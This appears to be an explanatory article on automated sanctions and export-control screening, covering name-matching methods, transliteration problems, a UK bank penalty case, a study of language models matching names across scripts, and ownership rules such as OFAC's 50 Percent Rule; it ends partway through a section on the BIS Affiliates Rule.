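# Evasion of automated sanctions and export-control screening

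## How automated screening works

Sanctions screening compares customers, payments and shipments with official lists of people, companies, ships and addresses that a government has restricted. Banks, insurers, exporters and chip sellers mostly use software for this, because they handle too many names for people to check by hand. The software looks for text that resembles an entry on a list, and a person usually has to decide whether the customer really is the listed party.

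### The lists and the duty behind them

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the main US sanctions list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). It contains thousands of names, along with aircraft and ships, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). US persons generally may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. OFAC's other lists carry narrower bans, for example on trading a company's securities.

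Export controls restrict goods and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps four lists of restricted parties. The most important for chips is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. Under BIS rules, the list also includes addresses, so an exporter that compares only names is using part of it. A licence is required whether the listed party is the purchaser, the forwarding agent or the end user, meaning whoever finally uses the goods, and BIS usually presumes that it will refuse one. The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List API* merges eleven lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments into one data feed for exporters' software.

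Since 28 January 2026, the UK has published one list, the UK Sanctions List, instead of two overlapping ones. The European Union and the UN Security Council issue their own. How many of these a firm checks depends on where it does business. A global bank may refuse to deal with anyone sanctioned by the US, the UN, the EU or its home country, while a small domestic bank may follow a single country's law.

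US sanctions apply to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone in the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches. Some programmes also cover US companies' foreign subsidiaries and foreign firms that re-export American goods. UK sanctions similarly apply to anyone acting in the UK, and to UK companies and nationals anywhere in the world, according to the UK government's *Starter guide to UK sanctions*.

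OFAC's regulations do not explicitly require any particular screening regime, according to *Weak Aliases*, a set of answers published by the agency. Firms' legal duty is to avoid dealing with listed parties, and screening is the most common way they try to meet it.

The duty is hard to meet because liability is strict. A firm can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was dealing with a listed party. In the US the maximum under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation as of January 2025, and one customer can produce many violations. The UK adopted the same approach for breaches from 15 June 2022. Before then, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the Treasury unit that enforces financial sanctions, had to show that a firm knew or had reasonable cause to suspect that it was breaching sanctions. *A New Era of Enforcement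 in UK Sanctions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, gives an example of the difference. In March 2026 OFSI imposed a civil penalty on a technology company for two payments, although it found no evidence of intent. Earlier payments to the same recipient did not count as breaches because they fell under the old standard.

Strict liability applies to civil penalties. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026) excludes criminal offences, which carry up to seven years in prison, from the change. OFAC may treat a sensible compliance programme as a mitigating factor and may halve the base penalty if a firm reports its own violation. Good screening may therefore reduce a firm's penalty as well as help it avoid violations.

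### One customer record, step by step

Suppose a bank opens an account for a fictional company, Aldoryn Shipping Co. Ltd, which appears on a sanctions list as Aldorin Shipping Company Limited. A clerk typed one letter wrong.

The bank must load a current copy of the sanctions list, either from the government or from a vendor that merges and reformats several lists. When the UK moved to a single list, it stopped updating the old one and stopped giving newly listed parties the identifier that many systems relied on. A system that still reads the old file will miss everyone added since, without reporting an error. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that testers found errors, omissions and late updates in vendor-supplied lists.

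**Cleaning the text.** The software puts both names into a common form by converting capitals to lowercase, removing punctuation and expanding abbreviations, so that "Co. Ltd" becomes "company limited". The Federal Reserve Board paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) uses 17 such replacements for organisation names and 37 for street addresses. These rules can introduce errors, since an abbreviation like "St." may mean "street" or "saint". The FCA found cases where titles in the name field lowered the score of a true match below the alert level, and where long names exceeded a system's character limit and failed without an alert.

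**Candidate search.** Comparing every customer with every entry is slow. In Allen and Hatfield's timing test, common matching algorithms took about seven milliseconds for 400 comparisons. At that rate, checking 10 million customers against a list of 20,000 names (an assumed figure) means 200 billion comparisons, which would take one such machine about 40 days. Systems therefore often make a fast first pass that picks a few plausible entries for each customer. Researchers call this pass blocking, though in sanctions law blocking means freezing property. If the first pass leaves out the right entry, the pair never gets a score, and changing later settings cannot recover the match.

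**Scoring.** Fuzzy matching scores each remaining pair by how similar the two strings are. One standard method, edit distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Dividing that count by the length of the longer string and subtracting the quotient from one gives a similarity between 0 and 100 percent. If capitals are ignored but nothing else is cleaned, turning the bank's version of the name into the listed one, which is 32 characters long, takes ten edits, so the score is 69. After cleaning, it takes one edit and the score is 97.

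An unrelated firm called Aldoria Shipping Company Limited would also score 97, because the score measures similarity in spelling, and thousands of shipping companies have three of those four words in their names.

Some tools then use facts other than the name. OpenSanctions, which publishes an open database of sanctions targets, offers a matcher that imitates OFAC's public search tool. According to OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, the matcher takes the best score across all of an entry's names and aliases, then can lower that score if the country, birth date or company number doesn't match.

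**Threshold and alert.** The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert. There is no official value. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend one for its own search tool because each search has its own facts and users must decide from their own risk assessments. Allen and Hatfield treat 80 to 95 as the realistic range, while OpenSanctions sets a default of 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1. These figures are not directly comparable because each scoring method spreads its scores differently. For the same reason, a bank that keeps its old threshold after changing software changes which matches raise alerts.

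In **level-1 review**, a person looks at the alert and either closes it or passes it on. OFAC publishes a sequence of questions for this step, which ask whether the hit is against a sanctions list or another list the vendor has included, whether one party is a person and the other a ship or company, and whether only one word of a longer name matches. If the answers don't rule out a match, the reviewer compares the full list entry (address, nationality, identity or tax numbers, date of birth, former names) with the bank's records, and seeks more information if much of it is missing. This comparison distinguishes the Aldoryn and Aldoria cases, provided the bank collected an address or a company number. The FCA found customer files in which the date of birth was missing or a placeholder.

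Reviewers also make mistakes. The FCA describes a wholesale bank whose software flagged salary payments connected to a sanctioned owner's ships. Its analysts, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped mandatory escalation and cleared the payments.

**Investigation.** An investigator confirms or rejects the match and works out what the law requires. Under OFAC's rules, the firm may have to freeze the property or refuse the transaction, or it may be able to go ahead because an exemption or licence applies. The firm has ten business days to report a freeze or a refusal.

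Firms repeat these steps for existing customers when the list or the customer's details change. About three-quarters of the firms in the FCA's proactive work screened names daily. Firms check payments in a similar way, usually before the money moves if the payment crosses a border. Reviewers have less information about a payment than about a customer, sometimes only a name and a country.

### Fifty thousand alerts for ten true matches

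A screening system can make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when it lets a listed party through, and a false alarm occurs when it flags someone who is not listed. With a given method and given data, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. Because listed parties are rare, preventing one more miss generally adds many false alarms.

In a hypothetical example, a bank has 10 million customers, of whom 10 are listed parties, and its screening system wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. That produces about 50,000 false alarms. Even if the system also catches all 10 listed parties, only about one alert in 5,000 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, a single pass through the customer base takes about 8,300 hours, roughly a year's work for five people.

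A reviewer could clear alerts for years without seeing a true match. This fits the FCA's finding that 95% of firms that rescreened their customers had identified no true match among them since 2022, though some of those firms may have missed customers who were listed.

The obvious remedy is a higher threshold. The table continues the example with further invented figures.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Review hours | Listed parties flagged, of 10 |
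|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.5% | 50,000 | 8,300 | 9 |
| 90 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,700 | 7 |
| 95 | 0.02% | 2,000 | 330 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 saves 40,000 reviews and misses two more listed parties, or 20,000 reviews saved per additional miss. That might be defensible if the saved hours go into better investigation. Raising it from 90 to 95 also misses two more but saves only 8,000 reviews, or 4,000 per miss. A compliance manager can't make this comparison in practice, because the figures in the last column are unknown. The saving appears in next month's workload report, whereas a miss appears only if a regulator, a journalist or a later investigation finds it.

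Real measurements show the same trade-off between recall, the share of true matches that the system finds, and precision, the share of reported matches that are true. When Allen and Hatfield raised the threshold from 80 to 95 on common fuzzy methods, precision rose and recall fell steeply. Their precision figures do not apply to a bank, because half of their test pairs were true matches, compared with one customer in a million in the example above.

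Besides adding to a firm's costs, false alarms hold up payments and can freeze the money of someone who merely shares a name with a listed party. OFAC tells such people to apply for a licence to get it back. Firms can also cut alerts without changing the threshold. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen large banks, describes lists of customers already cleared, whose repeat alerts the system suppresses. It also advises against screening for "weak aliases", the nicknames and common acronyms that match many unrelated parties. OFAC likewise does not expect firms to screen for them, and it generally imposes no penalty if a weak alias was the only clue and the firm runs a rigorous programme. Both measures reduce work by excluding some matches in advance, which is reasonable if the firm records what it excludes and why. The FCA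 found that some firms could not show they had recently reviewed such exclusions.

### Ordinary variation and deliberate evasion

Most odd spellings in a bank's records have nothing to do with sanctions. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* gives several examples of how they arise. Arabic and Hebrew leave many vowel sounds unwritten, so a name can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. People who emigrate shorten their names or take local ones. A list compiler translates a Russian company's legal form as "limited liability company" and puts it before the name, where a British or American clerk would not expect it.

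This sort of variation comes from repeated habits, so a firm can collect examples, write cleaning rules for them and set a threshold that catches most of the rest. Allen and Hatfield's harder test cases are of this kind. They asked a language model to propose "subtle and plausible deviations" from listed names and addresses.

Evasion differs from ordinary variation because the evader changes the text to get past the check. Suppose a system catches 95 out of 100 ordinary variants of a listed name. That rate is a fair forecast for a clerk's typing error, which lands on one of the hundred more or less at random. It doesn't predict how often the system will catch an evader, who needs only one of the other five and has a reason to look for it. The Wolfsberg Group concedes that screening can never detect every risk, because there are so many ways to alter a string and keep its meaning. It asks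 banks to pay particular attention to the points in a payment's life where someone could change or remove information to defeat the filter. Tests that use only typing errors don't show a bank how well its system handles these deliberate changes.

A listed party can also evade screening without changing the spelling of its name, by trading through a different company that is really registered and appears on no list. The software correctly finds no match for that company's name, even where the law treats the company as sanctioned because of who owns it. Evaders can also send goods by a different route. The FCA describes a wholesale bank that let a payment through because a logistics firm in a third country hid the goods' Russian destination. The bank's monitoring caught a later payment between the same parties, and the review that followed uncovered the first.

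Better name matching helps screeners detect evasion that relies on a different spelling. Detecting the use of a different company requires ownership records, and detecting a different route requires trade and shipping records. Setting the match threshold at 80 instead of 95 makes no difference in the last two cases.

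## Matching names across spellings and alphabets

In September 2022 the UK's Russia sanctions list included Dmitry Vladimirovich Ovsyannikov, a former governor of Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. His entry, reprinted in the Government of Jersey's *Annex to Notice*, gave his name in Cyrillic and his date of birth but no alternative spellings. On 6 February 2023 he applied for an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland, with a British passport that spelled his name differently. The English court that later tried him called him Dmitrii Ovsiannikov, which fits the regulator's description of the passport. The bank's sanctions software raised no alert.

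Both spellings are correct, and they differ in the way Russian names often do when written in Latin letters, so they are a fair test of the common comparison methods.

### How the comparison methods work

Edit distance is also called Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician who defined it in 1965. Software finds the smallest number of edits by filling in a grid. The cell D(i, j) holds the cheapest way to turn the first i characters of one name into the first j characters of the other, and each cell depends on three neighbours:

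D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

Here c is 0 if the two characters being compared are the same and 1 if they differ. The last cell gives the minimum number of edits. Turning "dmitry ovsyannikov" into "dmitrii ovsiannikov" takes three edits: changing the first y to i, adding an i, and changing the second y to i. The longer string has 19 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/19, or about 0.84.

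The list entry also has a patronymic, the middle name that Russians take from their father's first name. The full entry, "dmitry vladimirovich ovsyannikov", has 32 characters and is 14 edits from the passport name, so the score falls to 0.56. (Deleting the patronymic and then correcting the spelling would take 17 edits, but the shortest route uses two i's from "vladimirovich" to finish "dmitrii".) A correctly spelled "dmitry ovsyannikov" is also 14 edits from the full entry and has the same score, so on this measure the missing patronymic accounts for the entire drop.

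Users of Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, an export-screening tool, typically set their threshold at 80 percent. A system using plain edit distance with that threshold would flag the passport name against the short form of the listed name but miss it against the full entry.

Edit distance also gives every substitution the same weight. Replacing y with i, a change any reader of Russian names would ignore, adds as much to the distance as replacing y with k.

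Token methods split a name into words before comparing. **Token sort** puts the words in alphabetical order and then compares the strings, so "Ovsyannikov, Dmitry" and "Dmitry Ovsyannikov" become identical. It doesn't help when one name is missing a word. The patronymic in the list entry sorts to the end, and the passport name, which lacks it, still needs all 17 edits and scores 0.47.

**Token set** handles missing words. It finds the words that both names contain, then builds three strings: the shared words alone, the shared words plus the rest of one name, and the shared words plus the rest of the other. It compares the three with each other and keeps the best score. "Dmitry Ovsyannikov" scores 1.00 against the full entry because the entry contains both words. A customer record that contains only "Dmitry" also scores 1.00, which is one reason the method produces so many false alarms. When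 two names share no exact word, the method compares only the sorted strings, so "Dmitrii Ovsiannikov" scores 0.47 again.

Some tools pair each word with its closest counterpart and average the results. The screening vendor Salv does this as one part of its score, and in its worked example "rafiq" and "rafik" score 0.92. Scoring words by edit distance gives 0.71 for "dmitrii" against "dmitry" and 0.91 for "ovsiannikov" against "ovsyannikov", an average of 0.81. The tool's builder must then decide how to treat the unpaired "vladimirovich". Ignoring it leaves the average at 0.81, and counting it as zero lowers the average to 0.54.

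**Jaro-Winkler** counts the characters that two names share in roughly the same place. Two identical characters match if they are no further apart than half the length of the longer name, rounded down, minus one. Let m be the number of matches, a and b the lengths of the names, and t half the number of matched characters that come in a different order. The Jaro score is

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

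Winkler added a bonus for a shared beginning of p characters, up to four:

JW = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

"Dmitry" and "Dmitrii" share d, m, i, t and r, so their Jaro similarity is (5/6 + 5/7 + 5/5)/3, or 0.85. The Jaro-Winkler bonus for matching first letters raises it to 0.91. This bonus suits typing errors, which people seldom make in the first letters of a name. But "Marina" and "Martin" score 0.92, higher than the two spellings of Dmitry. If a different transliteration changes the first letter, the pair gets no bonus.

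**Phonetic codes** are meant to capture how a name sounds. Soundex, which dates from the early twentieth century and was built around English surnames, keeps the first letter, drops the vowels along with h, w and y, and turns the remaining consonants into digits by group (b, f, p and v are all 1, for example). It merges neighbouring letters that have the same digit and stops at four characters. Both spellings of Ovsyannikov become O125 and both spellings of Dmitry become D536, so the name in the passport matches the name on the list. The Nigerian surname Obasanjo also becomes O125, so it matches Ovsyannikov too. Gaddafi, Qaddafi and Kadafi are spellings of one man's name, but they get three different codes because Soundex keeps the first letter.

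| Method | Passport name against "dmitry ovsyannikov" | Passport name against the full list entry |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Token sort | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Token set | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Word pairing, average | 0.81 | 0.81 or 0.54 |
| Soundex | both words match | both words match, patronymic left over |

**Text embeddings** are long lists of numbers produced by a neural network, which is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar uses. Software compares two embeddings a and b by the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. This can match "Ocean Freight Company" with a Russian phrase that means the same thing, which comparing letters can't do. It helps less with people's names, because two different names may score as similar just because both are common Russian men's names. An analyst also can't point to the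 letters that produced the score. OpenSanctions gives that as its reason for building on traditional methods first, since banks must be able to explain and audit what their systems do.

Most systems combine several methods. OFAC's public search tool applies Jaro-Winkler and Soundex to the whole name and to its separate parts, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*. Only the name field allows for variant spellings, and the other fields use ordinary character matching, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021).

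### Why a name has several correct spellings

Transliteration means writing a name from one alphabet in another, and Russian has several official tables for it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets passport standards, publishes one in *Machine Readable Travel Documents*. British and American government bodies that standardise place names use another, BGN/PCGN's *Russian Romanization* (2019). The United Nations has a third, in a reference sheet called *Russian*. The three tables differ on й, the last letter of Дмитрий, and я, the fourth letter of Овсянников.

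| Table | й | я | Result | Similarity to "dmitry ovsyannikov" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO (passports) | i | ia | Dmitrii Ovsiannikov | 0.84 |
| BGN/PCGN (UK and US) | y | ya | Dmitriy Ovsyannikov | 0.95 |
| UN, in *Russian* | j | ja | Dmitrij Ovsjannikov | 0.84 |

The passport table gives exactly the spelling the court used. "Dmitry", the spelling on the 2022 sanctions list, comes from none of the three and is simply the form English readers are used to. The UK's own list is also inconsistent. Its entry for Ovsyannikov changed to "Dmitrii" in July 2023, but the UK government's *Sanctions Notice Russia 14 May 2026* (2026) spells another man's identical Cyrillic first name "Dmitriy".

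People from different countries fill in the unwritten short vowels of Arabic names differently. The passport table for Arabic leaves out the short-vowel marks and gives each consonant and long vowel a code, so عباس, usually written Abbas in English, becomes EBBAS. This spelling appears in the passport's machine-readable lines, but the name printed above them may be different because, as Ellis explains, Arabic speakers are generally free to choose their own Latin spelling when they apply for travel documents. Someone who has held several passports may therefore have several official names in Latin letters. The lawyers Nunnenkamp and Guo (2023), in *Tips For Sanctions Screening Of Non-Latin Language Entities*, cite a newspaper's count of at least 112 spellings for Muammar Gaddafi.

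Different Chinese names can become identical when written in the Latin alphabet. Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin, records the sound of a character, and many characters share a sound. Most documents also omit the marks for tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes otherwise identical syllables. 张伟 and 张薇 differ in tone, and 张伟 and 章伟 have different surnames, but all three names become "Zhang Wei". A screening system that has only that spelling can't tell them apart at any match threshold. The same name can also have different Latin spellings across Chinese languages. The surname 陈 is Chen in Mandarin and usually Chan in Hong Kong.

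Company names are even harder to match, because a Chinese firm's English name often isn't a direct rendering of its legal name. Nunnenkamp and Guo warn that someone who checks only the English name can vet the wrong company.

### The account at Halifax

OFSI, the UK regulator, published its findings about the bank in *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* in January 2026, without naming the customer. In a Reuters report carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, a person familiar with the matter named him as Ovsyannikov, and the dates and sums match those in his criminal case.

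OFSI compared the passport with the list and found a changed character and an extra character in the forename, a missing middle name, and a changed character in the surname. It called the character changes common equivalents in translating from Russian to English, but the software failed to reconcile them. OFSI also found that the bank had neither bought nor compiled enough alternative spellings for its sanctions data, and that fixing either weakness might have prevented the failure. It did not publish the bank's matching method or threshold, so the scores above illustrate the problem but may differ from those the bank's system calculated.

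The bank did have the passport spelling in a different database. On 7 February, the day after the account opened, a separate check for politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held prominent public office) matched the name against a commercial list. Bank of Scotland's parent, Lloyds Banking Group, bought a commercial list for that check but not for sanctions screening.

Staff began reviewing the alert on 20 February. A search of news coverage showed that the customer was under sanctions, but the reviewer wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had removed him from their lists. Only the EU had done so, after an EU court allowed his appeal. That removal took effect on 6 February, the day he applied for the account, which helps explain the mistake. Staff had no explicit instruction to pass every possible sanctions link to a sanctions team, and the account stayed open. The bank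 restricted it on 24 February, after an internal investigation of a related account. The account received £75,000 between 20 and 24 February.

The bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39, made up of four credits totalling £76,000 and 20 debits. OFSI halved the penalty from £320,000 to £160,000 because Lloyds had reported the breach promptly and voluntarily. It counted the failure to spot a transliteration variant as an aggravating factor because the bank already had the information it needed. It also criticised sanctions training that took no account of the heightened risk from Russia after 2022. Newer guidance limits the combined discount for disclosure and co-operation to 30%, according to OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026).

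OFSI made no finding that the customer used the spelling to deceive. It found that the payments had the effect of enabling him to circumvent sanctions, and it could penalise the bank without proving anyone's intent. The criminal case produced no finding of deception by spelling either. A jury convicted him of circumventing sanctions through the £76,000 in transfers, and of other offences, but reached no verdict on the charge about opening the account. The sentencing judge, Cockerill (2025), in *R -v- Dmitrii Ovsiannikov and Alexei Ovsiannikow*, was not sure that he knew of the UK sanctions when he applied, and sentenced him on the basis that the prosecution had not proved he knew of them before 7 February. She also accepted that he was entitled to the passport through his British father. RTÉ reported a sentence of 40 months in prison.

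So the software failed on ordinary spelling variants that can be predicted letter by letter from a published passport table. A system that misses these is unlikely to catch someone who deliberately chooses a spelling to evade it.

### What happens when a language model compares the names

Language models have read names in many scripts, so they might be able to match names without transliteration. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia. Each pair contains a person's usual name and another of their names, such as a birth name or pseudonym, both available in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The researchers matched each true pair with a false one, almost always involving someone with the same occupation, and asked the models whether the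 two names referred to the same person. They asked the same question about the same people in each script.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recognised 35.1% of the true pairs when both names were in Latin letters and the question was in Marathi. With both names in Devanagari it recognised 8.5%. It rejected more than 98% of the false pairs in either script. (The Latin figure is low partly because the task is hard: nothing in a pseudonym's letters need resemble the real name.)

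Most of the drop comes from a misplaced threshold. The model answers yes when its score, the strength of its "yes" minus the strength of its "no", is above zero. In Devanagari, true pairs mostly still scored higher than false ones, but nearly all scores fell below zero. Gopal and colleagues chose a constant using one set of pairs, then added it to every score in a held-out set of 120 pairs. The share of true pairs recognised rose from 5.8% to 80.8%, and the share of false pairs accepted rose from 0.8% to 5.0%.

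Moving the threshold raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on true and false pairs, where guessing gets 0.5) from 0.525 to 0.879. The best classifier the researchers could train on the model's internal activity reached 0.933, so moving the threshold closed 87% of the gap between the original model and that classifier. They also tried a more elaborate fix, altering the model's activity while it read the second name. With this change, the model recognised 33.5% of true pairs, compared with 31.2% when they only moved the threshold, to a point that kept false matches similarly rare.

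The remaining 13% also matters, because in Devanagari the model was slightly worse at ranking true pairs above false ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix. The same pattern appeared in Malayalam, a south Indian script, where the model recognised only 5.3% of 374 true pairs, although it scored a true pair above a false one about 92% of the time.

This is partly good news for anyone running a screening system, because a threshold is easy to change. But the right threshold differs from model to model. Gemma-2-2b, another small model, erred the other way in Marathi, accepting 91.8% of the true Devanagari pairs but rejecting only 25.2% of the false ones. A bank would have to set the threshold separately for each model, script and prompt language, using pairs it already knows to be true or false matches. A 5% false-match rate is also high for screening. If the candidate search passed the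 model 200,000 pairs in a week, that rate would mean 10,000 false alarms.

It is also unclear how much a model adds to ordinary string comparison. A classifier using five simple features, such as the number of characters the two names share, also reached 0.933 on the original test. When the researchers rebuilt the false pairs so that the names looked more alike, the string classifier fell to 0.796, while the classifier trained on the model's activity scored 0.908. The second comparison is more relevant because a screening system, after its candidate search, has to distinguish between similar-looking names that belong to different people.

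Automatically converting the names to Latin letters did not reliably help. The five conversion schemes that Gopal and colleagues tried reproduced the spelling people actually use for only 0.8 to 4.5% of the names. Using the real Latin spelling instead restored the Latin-script result. These tests covered only person names in two Indian scripts and open models of up to 24 billion parameters, so the findings may not carry over to Cyrillic or Arabic, or to the much larger models now available.

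### Defences, and the false alarms they add

Comparing names in their original script removes the transliteration step, so Дмитрий Овсянников is the same string whichever transliteration table a passport office uses. The UK list now has fields for the original spelling, its script and its language. US lists generally lack them, according to Nunnenkamp and Guo, who advise firms to check the government's original announcement. For a Chinese company, they also advise getting the legal name in characters from its business licence, along with its Social Credit Code, the registration number.

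Comparing names in their original script adds few false alarms. The new ones come from people who share a listed person's Cyrillic name but spell it differently in Latin letters. For Chinese names, the method removes a great many false alarms, since 张伟 no longer matches 章伟, though both are written "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters. However, the original spelling may be missing. A British passport carries no Cyrillic name, so Halifax would have had to ask for one. The list can also be wrong, as in the Jersey annex, which prints the Cyrillic name of an Oleg Lebedev in the entry for Igor Lebedev.

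Where the original script isn't available, a firm can **generate variants**, adding to each list entry the spellings that the standard tables produce. The ICAO table alone would have made the 2022 entry an exact match for both words on the passport. Some official entries already list variants. In the Jersey annex, the entry for Serhiy Kurchenko, a Ukrainian businessman, has 20 alternative names, 19 of which are the other combinations of five spellings of his first name with four spellings of his patronymic. The entry for Ovsyannikov in the same document has none. By July 2023 his entry included the passport spelling, according to OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2023), but with the patronymic attached. Against that alias, "Dmitrii Ovsiannikov" scores only 0.58 on plain edit distance but 1.00 on token set. Variants therefore help only if the scoring method also tolerates a missing middle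 name.

Each extra spelling is another string that an innocent customer's name can resemble. In the earlier example, a bank with 10 million customers had 50,000 false alarms at a threshold of 80. If variants tripled the number of strings, there would be at most 150,000 false alarms, and fewer in practice because variants of one name mostly catch the same customers. A firm can avoid the extra strings by folding the variants together, for instance by treating y, j and i as one letter and a double i as single. Both spellings of Dmitry then become "dmitri", but the Dutch name Jan, the Scottish name Ian and the Chinese surname Yan all become "ian". This problem is worst for short names, so a firm might reasonably fold only longer names, or only names that it has some reason to think are Slavic.

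Rules can also miss spellings that people use, as the conversion results from Gopal and colleagues suggest. Passport spellings that a firm already holds can usefully supplement the rules, and Lloyds had one such spelling in its list of politically exposed persons. Firms can measure what their rules still miss, and the FCA does this from outside by running altered names through firms' systems.

**Look-alike characters** such as the Cyrillic А, С, О and Р appear the same as Latin A, C, O and P, but a computer stores them as different characters, so each one counts as an edit. They turn up innocently when people type on two keyboards. The official lists contain them too. In the Jersey annex, the Cyrillic spelling of Ruslan Balbek's first name begins with a Latin P. The remedy is to convert look-alikes to one alphabet before scoring, but only in words that mix alphabets. A word written entirely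 in Cyrillic needs transliteration instead, because swapping letters by appearance would turn Рома (Roma) into "Poma". Converting only mixed words adds almost no false alarms. An alert on every mixed word would add more, mostly from typing habits and badly scanned documents, so it makes sense to record the mixture as one fact among others for the reviewer.

**Dates of birth** let a firm accept weaker name matches without having too many to review. Suppose a bank lowers its name threshold until a million customer-and-entry pairs qualify. If birth dates are spread evenly over sixty years, two unrelated people share one about once in 22,000 pairs, so requiring an exact match on the date leaves about 46. Real dates are less evenly spread, and placeholders such as 1 January would make them more uneven. The rule would probably have caught the Halifax account, because the date in the sentencing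 remarks, 21 February 1977, is also the date on the list, and a word-by-word score of 0.81 on the name is not a weak match.

Using the date of birth to reject matches is riskier. OpenSanctions makes its penalty for a mismatched date optional. On 14 May 2026, three days after listing Dmitriy Shevchenko, the UK government changed the month of birth in his entry. A system that discarded any match with a different birth date could have let him through in the meantime, even with his name spelled correctly. Lowering the score for a mismatch, or adding a note for the reviewer, keeps the alert but leads to some extra reviews.

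**Identity numbers** produce hardly any false alarms, because two people or companies almost never share one. But matching on them finds few people, since many list entries have no number and people replace their passports. Ovsyannikov's British passport was ten days old when he applied for the account, so a list entry from 2022 could not have included its number.

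## Finding the listed owner behind a company

Matching names, birth dates and identity numbers can catch a listed party that is itself the customer, but not one that deals through an unlisted company. From 2015 to 2020 Cadence Design Systems, a California firm that sells tools for designing chips, supplied a Chinese customer called Central South CAD Center. That name was on no list and shares no word with the name of the listed military university that received the goods. GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, managed $20 million for a Guernsey partnership called Prosperity Investments, which was also on no list. According to OFAC, the money came from a Russian oligarch whom it sanctioned in 2018. A flawless name check would have cleared both customers, and the front companies in the US chip prosecutions pose the same problem.

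Because the law often reaches such companies through the people who own or control them, a screener has to know how much ownership counts.

### How much ownership counts

Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company counts as sanctioned if listed parties together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. US persons must freeze its property even if its name is not on any list.

An indirect stake counts only if it runs through a company that itself meets the test, and then it counts in full. Software can apply the rule by building up a set S, which at first holds only the listed parties. For each company c it computes

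s(c) = the sum of the stakes in c held by members of S

If s(c) is at least 50 percent, c joins S. The software repeats the pass until no company joins.

Suppose Aldorin Shipping Company Limited, the fictional listed company from the opening example, and Maren, a fictional listed businessman, hold stakes in the companies below.

| Company | Shareholders | Stake that counts in the US | Sanctioned under the US rule | Above the UK's ownership line |
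|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellmar | Aldorin 60%, others 40% | 60% | yes | yes |
| Corvane | Bellmar 50%, others 50% | 50% | yes | no |
| Dunmere | Aldorin 25%, Maren 25%, others 50% | 50% | yes | no |
| Garrith | Aldorin 20%, Bellmar 30%, others 50% | 50% | yes | no |
| Eastholm | Aldorin 49%, its manager 51% | 49% | no | no |
| Fennick | Eastholm 100% | 0% | no | no |

The first pass adds Bellmar, through a direct stake, and Dunmere, through two combined stakes. The second pass adds Corvane and Garrith because Bellmar is now in the set. The third pass adds nothing.

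Multiplying percentages down the chain gives the wrong answer. Corvane is sanctioned even though Aldorin's economic share of it is only 30% (60% of 50%), while Fennick is not sanctioned even though Aldorin's share is 49%. Eastholm is one point below the 50% threshold, so its stake in Fennick does not make Fennick sanctioned.

US persons can in principle deal with Eastholm, but they have to watch who acts for it. OFAC says, for example, that they may not enter into a contract that a listed individual signs, even on behalf of a company that is not sanctioned. They also need to know whether the manager really owns the 51 percent, because if he holds it for Aldorin, Aldorin's true stake is 100 percent. An investigator would have strong reason to ask when he bought the shares, what he paid and where the money came from, since Aldorin's stake fell from 60 to 49 percent in the week of the listing.

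The UK and the EU also test for control. The UK's ownership threshold is more than 50 percent, so a stake of exactly half falls outside it, and OFSI doesn't normally add up the stakes of separate listed parties unless they have some joint arrangement. On shares alone, the UK rule covers only Bellmar. But it also covers a company if a listed person can appoint or remove most of its directors, or could reasonably be expected to get the company to do what they want. Eastholm may well be covered on that basis, even though the American rule doesn't cover it. EU guidance uses similar signs of control, but it does add up the stakes of several listed parties.

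Software can add up ownership percentages, but it can't determine whether someone could make a company do what he wants. Even judges have struggled with this question. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal remarked in *Mints v National Bank Trust* that the UK wording might make President Putin the controller of everything in Russia. Later judgments have read the wording more narrowly.

### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

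Until September 2025 the Entity List had no ownership test. Exports to a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company did not need a licence merely because of its parent, though BIS treated the connection as a red flag that called for further checks.

On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List and the Military End-User List to foreign companies that listed entities own by 50 percent or more (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). BIS counts both direct and indirect stakes and adds them together. It also counts stakes held by unlisted companies that are restricted because of their own owners (BIS, 2025), so the set-building procedure above works here too.

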